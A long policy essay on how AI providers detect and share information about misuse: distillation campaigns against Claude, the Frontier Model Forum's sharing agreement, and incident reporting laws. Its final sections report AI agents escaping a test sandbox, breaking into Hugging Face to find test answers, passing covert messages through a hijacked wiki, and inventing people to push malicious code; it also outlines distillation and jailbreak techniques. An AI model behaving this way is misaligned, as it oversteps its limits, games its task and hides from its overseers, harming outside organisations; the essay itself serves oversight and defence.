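All 16 million exchanges took place on Claude. Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it work out who was responsible. It gave no figures for those platforms, so the best-counted case of cross-provider misuse covers only one provider.

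Anthropic could apparently also detect the campaigns without anyone else's data, because it could see enough of the actors' many accounts to find the pattern. The average account made only about 700 exchanges, and a typical prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless. But variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

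Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions. It described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) presented the matter as a dispute over what counts as theft and what is normal industry practice.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee. The letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from Chen and Zhang. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former dean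 of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. His point about distillation in general is fair, but it does not explain the alleged use of fake accounts.

By September Anthropic had extended its accusations to seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime. It published these counts:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
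|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | none | no count | |

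The September figures cover periods too different for their total to be meaningful. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire February count, but better detection may explain part of the rise.

Zhipu's campaign is the clearest example of distillation across providers. Its researchers wanted to copy cybersecurity skills and began with Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's safeguards hindered them, so they switched to another US company's top model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. They then used an older Claude model mainly to grade that model's answers, which is presumably how Anthropic learned they were using it. Anthropic did not name the other company or say whether that company had noticed anything.

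### Who is harmed by distillation

Google also found attempts to copy its models through distillation. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Google traced such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that distillation does not typically put average users at risk and that the risk falls mainly on model developers and service providers.

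Anthropic argues that the danger is wider because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also says that, in its own experiments, a distilled model could help someone reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contained little about either. This makes the danger plausible, but Anthropic does not cite an attack that a distilled model made possible. It also has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and it used the February accusations to argue for US export controls on advanced chips.

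Some of the campaigns harmed ordinary users in another way. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own customers' conversations into Claude to produce training data. The conversations from Xiaomi alone contained names, contact details and company information from hundreds of people.

Still, distillation mainly harms the company whose model is copied. The large counts are good evidence that providers have a business reason to cooperate, but they are little help in estimating how often fraudsters or hackers use several providers against the public.

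### Cases that threatened the public

The evidence is strongest when two providers have each found suspicious activity in their own records. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, and Anthropic then found a Kenyan influence operation on Claude. One person was producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The posts praised a government minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The tip led Anthropic to ban the account, but Anthropic could not establish who was behind the campaign, which did not appear to have reached any real audience.

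A Chinese app studio exposed more people to fraud through over 20 dating apps, claiming that everyone on them was human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real ones. Another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, who joined video calls to make the apps more convincing, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures. Anthropic told the other AI companies involved, as well as Apple and Google, whose app stores the studio had deceived. Anthropic did not report how it first noticed the operation or how much money users lost.

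Sharing suspicion scores would probably have done little to catch the studio. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and a company that edits profile pictures has even less reason to suspect a customer. The other providers needed to know what Anthropic's investigation had found.

Earlier sharing might have helped in a case involving biological research. In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, was meant to alter how a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The competitor would have received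 the request without knowing that another company's model would not answer it.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it did not report the competing model's answers.

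A Russian-speaking extortionist used several AI providers without opening accounts in their own name. They broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole the vendor's keys to several companies' models, and used stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and others. They then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic did not describe what the extortionist did with the other companies' models. It said that in its hacking cases generally, it had informed authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

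In other cases the use of a second provider is only an inference:

- A man or woman in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write fake news and at least 1,500 descriptions of images to go with it. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic concluded that the operator probably took the descriptions to another company's model.
- A Chinese hacking group used Gemini "and other AI tools" to compile information on individuals, including people in Pakistan, as Google Threat Intelligence Group reported. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets but did not name the other tools or say whether it had told the companies behind them.
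- A Russian influence operation asked ChatGPT for prompts that OpenAI thought were meant for other companies' video models. Separately, a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to work on automating phishing with DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). This shows what the users wanted to do, not that they succeeded.

In several of these cases, a provider learned about the other model only because the actor revealed it, for example by asking one model to write prompts for another. Someone who kept the tasks separate would leave no such clue. The published cases may therefore overrepresent careless actors.

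### Resellers and disguised models

A reseller can make one actor look like many customers, or make several actors look like a single customer. In February Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic warned another provider about such an account, that provider might trace the activity to the wrong company.

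One account that looked like a single user's belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Banning the account stopped all of them for a time but did not reveal to Anthropic who the others were. Only the reseller might know, and it has little reason to help.

Customers do not always know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage and judge whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could see the request, but it came from an account in Moonshot's proxy network. A fraudulent reseller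 sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

Criminals also build services on other firms' models. Google's investigators found that Xanthorox, advertised as an independent model for malicious use, relied on open-source tools and commercial models whose restrictions had been bypassed. The companies supplying those commercial models might recognise and ban the service's accounts, but would probably not know who its customers were.

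Some resellers keep copies of their customers' exchanges and sell them. SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its models. Such a buyer does not need an account with the original provider, so even a perfect comparison of accounts would miss the purchase.

### Models that run privately

Anyone can download an open-weight model. If they run it on their own computers, as the operators behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently did, no AI provider can cut off access.

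Banning a user can achieve little once the software they built runs on models the provider doesn't control. According to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to design a system for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The finished system used models on local machines, so banning the consultant's account interrupted further development but didn't stop the surveillance. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for choosing which air defences to attack, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan, and connected it to a privately run model that Anthropic could not block when it banned the researcher from Claude.

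Provider records remain useful even when people have private models, because those people still use commercial services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese operations that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy, even though Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not tell why the operators had chosen an American model. ChatGPT may have been better or just more convenient, and either advantage could disappear as open-weight models improve.

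### Why the total is unknown

Providers decide which cases to publish and whom to blame. Anthropic shares its findings "when relevant", and it described the cases in its September report as notable and novel, not typical. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI acknowledged that it was only one part of the AI world and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that helped give a fuller account. These reports do not use a common sample, and none gives the number of investigations that found no second provider.

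Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, only the Kenyan one was discovered through a tip from another AI company, and the Bangladeshi one probably involved a second model. The other seven did not necessarily use only Claude. For instance, a French advertising agency's network of fake news sites had commenters with AI-generated profile photos, which Claude could not have made. The agency may have used another provider or run an image generator on its own computer.

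Even comparing complete lists of banned users would not show how common cross-provider misuse is. In an invented example, two providers each have 1,000 misusers, and 400 people misuse both services. Each provider independently catches and bans a random quarter of its misusers. The first bans 250 people, about 100 of whom also misuse the second service. The second catches about 25 of those 100, so only about 10% of the names on each list match, although 40% of each provider's misusers misuse both services.

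To correct for this, the companies would have to divide the share of matches by the share of misusers that the other provider catches. Here that gives 10% / 25% = 40%. In practice, nobody knows what share a provider catches, because nobody knows how many misusers escape detection. Tips between companies would inflate the estimate, since someone whom OpenAI reports to Anthropic is more likely to end up on both lists.

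## What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The best-documented channel for warnings between AI companies is an agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement sets out what they may tell one another and what a company may do with what it learns. As far as outsiders can tell, it doesn't require any of them to share anything.

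Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, partly to create secure ways to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF began cautiously, by making sure researchers at other companies noticed what a member had already published, such as OpenAI's reports on misuse. Going beyond published material took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

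### What the agreement covers

The agreement concerns large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and advanced hacking. Whatever a member shares must fit one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. One example is a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. A member might share the internet addresses that a group of hackers used.
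- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause widespread harm. A developer might find in testing that its new model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, and warn the others before their own models reach that level.

Some of the cases Anthropic has published fit these categories better than others. The case of the extortionist who stole keys to several companies' models fits because it involved unauthorized access. The studio behind the fake dating apps cheated lonely people without breaking into anything or posing a threat comparable to a biological weapon. Anthropic warned the other AI companies about the studio, but read literally, the FMF's categories would not cover that warning. Companies can still share such tips outside the agreement, though without whatever legal protection it provides.

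The Forum keeps the scope narrow deliberately. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad sharing overwhelms people with information they can't use, while a short list of serious risks brings together the teams working on them. This is sensible for jailbreaks, but it makes members unlikely to share weak suspicions about accounts. In the earlier illustration with four providers, combining weak suspicions increased the number of misusers caught.

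### What a recipient may do with it

The same brief lists nine permitted uses, all of them limited to safety and security:

- detecting threats, which includes building profiles of the people behind them, and monitoring for unusual behaviour or unauthorised access;
- strengthening safeguards, fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems, and planning how to respond to incidents;
- training models to be safer, and testing how safe and secure they are;
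- safety research, and internal rules on safety and security.

A company that shares information with a competitor would worry most about the competitor training on it. Suppose Google gives OpenAI 500 prompts that trick Gemini into explaining how to attack a power grid. OpenAI is allowed to use them to generate thousands of similar prompts and train its own model to refuse them, but not to make its model better at hacking. Google would have trouble checking which OpenAI had done, so it would have to trust OpenAI to keep its safety work separate from its commercial work.

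The list doesn't explicitly mention banning accounts, but the uses concerning detection and safeguards probably cover it, since it would be odd to let a company profile an attacker and then forbid it to ban the attacker's account.

### From one company's discovery to another's fix

Public documents describe the beginning and end of this process better than the middle. In a hypothetical case, a tester at Anthropic discovers that Claude will help write ransomware if told it is for a school exercise.

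1. Anthropic confirms that the trick works reliably, then decides whether to tell the other members. The FMF calls sharing voluntary and has not said whether members expect one another to report certain discoveries.
2. Anthropic checks that the discovery fits a category. A jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks does.
3. It sends the details through the FMF's system, which the FMF describes as secure and confidential. How the system works, whether every member receives every item and how long this takes are not public.
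4. OpenAI tries the trick on its own models. It might work as it stands, work after some rewording, or fail.
5. If it works, OpenAI trains its model to resist it or adds a filter. The FMF says that shared information has led to improvements like this, but it has not described a particular one.
6. OpenAI could tell Anthropic whether the fix held. The FMF's accounts of the agreement don't mention feedback of this kind.

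Members can't share a jailbreak that never reaches any of their safety teams, which can happen when the person who finds it works for none of the six. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, and that its authors had to go through personal contacts. Most researchers don't have such contacts.

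At the fourth step, OpenAI also has to decide how urgent the problem is, and until recently the companies had no common scale for that. In the autumn of 2026, the FMF published the first version of a scale for cyber jailbreaks. It combines scores for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The FMF still has to test whether different people rate the same jailbreak similarly, as its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* acknowledges. If they don't, Microsoft will not learn much from a "severe" rating by Google.

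AI developers could benefit a lot from sharing jailbreaks quickly. Suppose one jailbreak works on all six companies' models, and each company, working independently, has the same chance of finding it on any given day and would take 60 days on average. The first company would then find it after an average of 60 / 6 = 10 days. If it tells the others at once, all six know after an average of 10 days instead of 60. If the message takes a month to arrive, the average rises to only about 30 days, because some companies find the jailbreak themselves while they wait.

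In practice, the companies' testers read the same research and try similar things, so their discoveries would overlap and sharing would help less. But sharing flaws has a great advantage over pooling suspicion scores, because nobody needs to work out which accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI can fix the flaw without learning anything about Anthropic's customers.

### A first year without figures

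In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the FMF reported that its members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts in biology and hacking. A dual-use prompt is one that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might write, such as a question about how a virus evades immunity.

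The test sets may be the most useful result so far. Zhipu's researchers moved to another company's model because they thought its safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's. If all six members test their models on the same difficult prompts, they can find such gaps before someone like Zhipu does. The FMF said it hoped to say more about these resources later in the year.

In May the FMF called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say how many items the members had shared, which members had contributed, how long fixes took or whether any fix had stopped an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives specific figures for other work, such as a round of research grants totaling more than $5.2 million for 11 recipients. Its page on information sharing describes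 the agreement and the three categories but gives no figures for what the companies shared.

Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret makes sense because publishing them would help attackers, but members could publish totals with little risk. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning, for example, that members shared 40 jailbreaks last year and that half of them worked on another developer's model. Outsiders could finally tell how much members use the channel. The operators of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) publish their error rates every month without revealing anyone's trades.

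The missing figures matter more because sharing is voluntary. A company that reports a jailbreak spends staff time and admits a weakness to its competitors, who get most of the benefit. If each member contributed one discovery, each would receive five, but a member that contributed nothing would still receive five. Perhaps the companies keep track of who contributes, but nobody else can.

### Comparing notes on distillation

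Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation. The FMF's own account of the agreement, published in May, doesn't mention distillation, and its publications don't describe what the three companies share. Details of suspected actors and their methods would fit the "threats" category, because distillers often use accounts they aren't entitled to have.

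The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from six weeks earlier, does explain what the companies are looking for. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually hide most of it. A distiller tries to recover that reasoning because it makes excellent training material. The distiller can, for example, ask for worked solutions to many hard problems, give the model a flawed chain of reasoning to correct, or have it grade other models' answers and explain every grade.

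All of these requests have innocent uses. Students want worked solutions, and developers routinely use one model to grade another. As in the campaigns against Claude, the pattern across many requests reveals a distiller, and a second company's records can help to expose that pattern. In Zhipu's campaign, the other American company could see a customer asking many security questions, while Anthropic could see a customer requesting a lot of grading. Together, the two sets of requests look like a system for producing training data.

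Companies had noticed suspicious activity on each other's services before. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI later told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically and used third-party routers to get around its restrictions.

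The April arrangement is the nearest thing AI companies have to joint surveillance. A report of distillation describes what somebody is doing, possibly on several services at once, whereas a report of a jailbreak describes a weakness in a model. The arrangement is still more like the requests that exchanges send each other than like the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). There is no sign of a common database, so one company has to become suspicious before the others know what to search for.

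It is hard to say whether the arrangement has worked. The largest campaigns Anthropic has reported took place between May and July, after the sharing had begun, but without it Anthropic might have found fewer of them or stopped them later. Some distillation also leaves little for the companies to compare. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but purchases of other people's conversations much harder. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls the industry's defences necessary but insufficient, and Just Security wants the US government to impose sanctions on the developers responsible.

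### Safety or market share

Critics can fairly object that the companies are using a safety agreement to protect their business. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, observed that people largely regard distillation by researchers as legitimate unless the aim is a model that will compete commercially with the original. On that view, distillation is wrong because of the competition. The FMF's definition has a similar problem, because it treats distillation as authorised when a company copies its own model or an open licence permits the copying. A careless developer that strips the safeguards from a small copy of its own model is therefore authorised, and a rival that copies the model without permission is not, even if it adds excellent safeguards.

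Just Security accepts that American developers have a lot of money at stake, since they spend billions on computing power and hope to earn it back by selling access to their models. It also raises the charge of hypocrisy, because those developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

The security reply has two parts. The first is that distillation speeds up the work of foreign rivals, whose governments can then use the results in cyberattacks on the United States. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, made this argument to a House subcommittee on the FMF's behalf (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The second part is Anthropic's argument about lost safeguards, to which Meserole added that criminals of every kind can use a model without safeguards once its developer releases it openly.

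Just Security supports the military part of this claim with Jamestown Foundation research, which found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that the Chinese military wants these models, but not that the useful part came from Claude or ChatGPT. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign adds to a model's abilities.

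The security argument is convincing for some skills and weak for others. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, a freely downloadable copy is dangerous regardless of who loses money. Copying a model's ability to write advertisements mostly hurts the company whose model was copied. The FMF could weaken the objection by saying which kinds of skills its members share information about.

Commercial interests can also encourage sharing. Distillation by the same people harms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the three companies have a reason to keep sharing information about it when public attention moves elsewhere. Stock exchanges have less reason to cooperate, and Cumming and Johan suspected that they share less than government commissions do because they compete. The AI companies are unsure how much the law lets them tell each other, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance,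 above all on distillation.

### How the agreement compares with the exchanges'

The exchanges' Intermarket Surveillance Group (ISG) is the obvious comparison, since it is also a private club of competitors with a written agreement.

| | ISG | FMF agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Authorised market operators from many countries, with rules against market abuse | Six US companies that develop or deploy frontier models |
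| Duty to answer | Members agree to share what another member needs for regulation | None known; sharing is voluntary |
| Confidentiality | Strict; for regulatory use only | Confidential; nine uses, all for safety and security |
| Oversight | No regulator supervises the group, but regulators supervise its members | A board of the members' representatives |

The two handle confidentiality similarly, and their oversight seems similar too, except in what happens to a member that neglects its duties. The law requires an American exchange to police its members, and an exchange that fails to do so can lose its registration, so it needs other exchanges' records. An AI company can stay in the market even if it never looks for distillers or shares jailbreaks with other developers.

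It is also unclear what would happen to a company that misused the information it received. The FMF has published summaries of the agreement but not the text, and the summaries mention no penalty, complaints procedure or outside check. Meserole calls it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the terms of membership. A member could presumably sue another for breaching confidentiality, but only if the text allows it and the breach is discovered.

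The FMF's board, whose members come mostly from the companies' policy and public affairs departments, would have to deal with any dispute. The organisation had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, which is plenty for a secure mailing list and a series of meetings but wouldn't pay for anything like the CAT, whose budget is roughly 50 times as large.

### Who is outside

To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of taking safety seriously, and will help pay for the FMF's safety work for at least three years, according to the FMF's *Membership*. The capability requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the FMF's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

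Chinese developers would probably meet that standard. According to Just Security, their models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The developers might not meet the safety requirements, because members must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks and have a process that can delay a release. Politics seems an even bigger obstacle. Members would find it hard to discuss DeepSeek's fake accounts if DeepSeek were part of the discussion. But without Chinese members, a Chinese researcher who finds a jailbreak useful for making a biological weapon has no obvious way to warn the American companies, and those companies have no obvious way to warn Chinese developers.

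The absence of Elon Musk's xAI is harder to explain. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing voluntary safety commitments at the White House on September 29, 2026, so it is willing to make promises about safety alongside its competitors. It is not public whether xAI has asked to join the FMF or the FMF has invited it.

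The FMF includes some very large cloud hosts: Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power and host other companies' models. It doesn't include the many smaller hosts that offer open-weight models, or the resellers through whom many of the users in Anthropic's reports got access to developers' models. Someone banned by all six members could open an account with one of these hosts or resellers the same day, and the company would receive no warning under the agreement.

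The FMF said in February that it would try out sharing with companies outside its membership, and in May that it was exploring links with governments. By September, the FMF's *Publications*, which lists its news as well as its reports, had no announcement about either. The rating scale for jailbreaks came out later with supporting statements from five of the six members, all except Meta. Several members also have their own voluntary channels to the US government. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, much as the exchanges once warned that the SEC's planned surveillance system would duplicate their work.

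Companies have also been forming other groups. In July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 30 companies, after a security breach involving an OpenAI agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). The alliance aims to build open tools for defence, and Microsoft belongs to both it and the FMF (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). Those three companies are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Microsoft could learn through the FMF of an attack that the alliance's other members urgently need to know about, but it might not be allowed to tell them, because the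 FMF restricted sharing to its own members when it announced the agreement.

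## Who is told when an AI model causes an incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools.) Nobody had told the agents to do this, so OpenAI had no customer to ban or warn other providers about. But Hugging Face and the maker of the software the agents had exploited needed to know quickly whose agents they were. Governments and other developers running similar tests also had reasons to want the details.

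### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, so that everyone can learn and prevent future problems. Incident reporting is for oversight and goes one way, usually from a company to an authority, within a set time after a defined kind of event. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage while the incident is under way.

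The Hugging Face break-in called for all three, because each recipient needed different information. Hugging Face needed a list of stolen credentials within hours so it could cancel them. A regulator would want to know why OpenAI's controls had failed, which takes weeks to establish. Other developers needed to know how the agents got out, but had no use for the list of credentials.

Responding to an incident can also require help that neither a report nor an alert provides. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own computers.

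### Two companies investigating one break-in

OpenAI's technical report gives an unusually detailed chronology of one incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, inside a sandbox (an environment cut off from the internet). The models could reach JFrog's Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. On July 8 they used a flaw in it to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into its systems, partly with credentials that its users had left exposed online.

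Hugging Face detected the intrusion, told law enforcement and went public on July 16. It did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity on their own network, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. In its investigation, Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on July 21.

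These are the same kinds of indicators providers would exchange about a human hacker. If the two companies had compared them on July 17, OpenAI might have stopped the test two days before agents took control of parts of its own infrastructure. Hugging Face would have gained less, because the break-in had ended on July 13.

The warning would have had to come earlier to protect Hugging Face. On May 26 an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. That day, agents in an unrelated task also used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the hacking test itself, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

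A warning in May might have led Hugging Face to search for other exposed credentials, though this is a guess. On July 10 the agents found 14 exposed credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July break-in.

OpenAI did send one alert quickly. On July 6, a day after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory, it told JFrog about the flaw they had used. JFrog could then protect its other customers, but the agents got out two days later through a different, previously unknown flaw.

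### Other incidents and their delays

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour.

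This activity began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement. By then AISI could have read that capable agents were attacking outsiders to finish a test, but it had not yet reconsidered its policy of giving agents open internet access. OpenAI had released few details, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other AI executives were publicly asking for more. Still, an alert helps only if the recipient checks its own tests for the same weakness.

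ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes two more cases. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. Transluce told the Canadian government on September 28. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

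In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip, which never reached a detective, as spam. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

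The table adds one case in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, wrote about 18,000 posts there, and used it to pass messages to one another.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Who learned of it, and when | Time from start to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, July 19–20 | Police, by July 16; public, July 16; Hugging Face learned whose agents they were on July 20, and the public on July 21 | 5 days for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's part in it |
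| AISI's hacking tests | July 25–28 | AISI, July 28 | GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, before publication; public, August 4 | 10 days |
| Canadian government site | May 28 and June 9 | Transluce | Canadian government, September 28 | At least 4 months |
| False police tip | July 18 | Anthropic | Public, October 9 | 83 days |
| German wiki | From May | Outside researchers | European Commission, date undisclosed; public, early September | More than 3 months |

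The Canadian archive and the Philadelphia police were the ones who needed to know, but neither runs an AI model, so an alert to other AI companies would have done little for them. At most, another developer might have learned to check whether its own agents were filling in real forms.

The delays also have different causes. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, then told Hugging Face the same day, so a legal deadline that runs from discovery would have changed almost nothing. In the wiki case, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A deadline could have shortened that delay if the law covered the incident.

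### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the Act's deadlines.

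| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | The same definition | A "serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
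| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Must anyone tell other developers? | No | No | No |

A report under any of these laws is unlikely to warn another developer. Under SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, California may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state must also produce an annual summary, but its information will be anonymized and combined, so it would be too late and too vague to help anyone stop an attack.

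The reports can also be very short. According to IRMI, New York will ask for the date of the event, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, which could matter a good deal because outsiders discovered both the German wiki and the attempts in Canada.

### Why California received no report on Hugging Face

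An official at California's emergency office told a hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that is a defensible reading of SB 53. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, and three of the four kinds of incident the law lists require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

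In the remaining kind of incident, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

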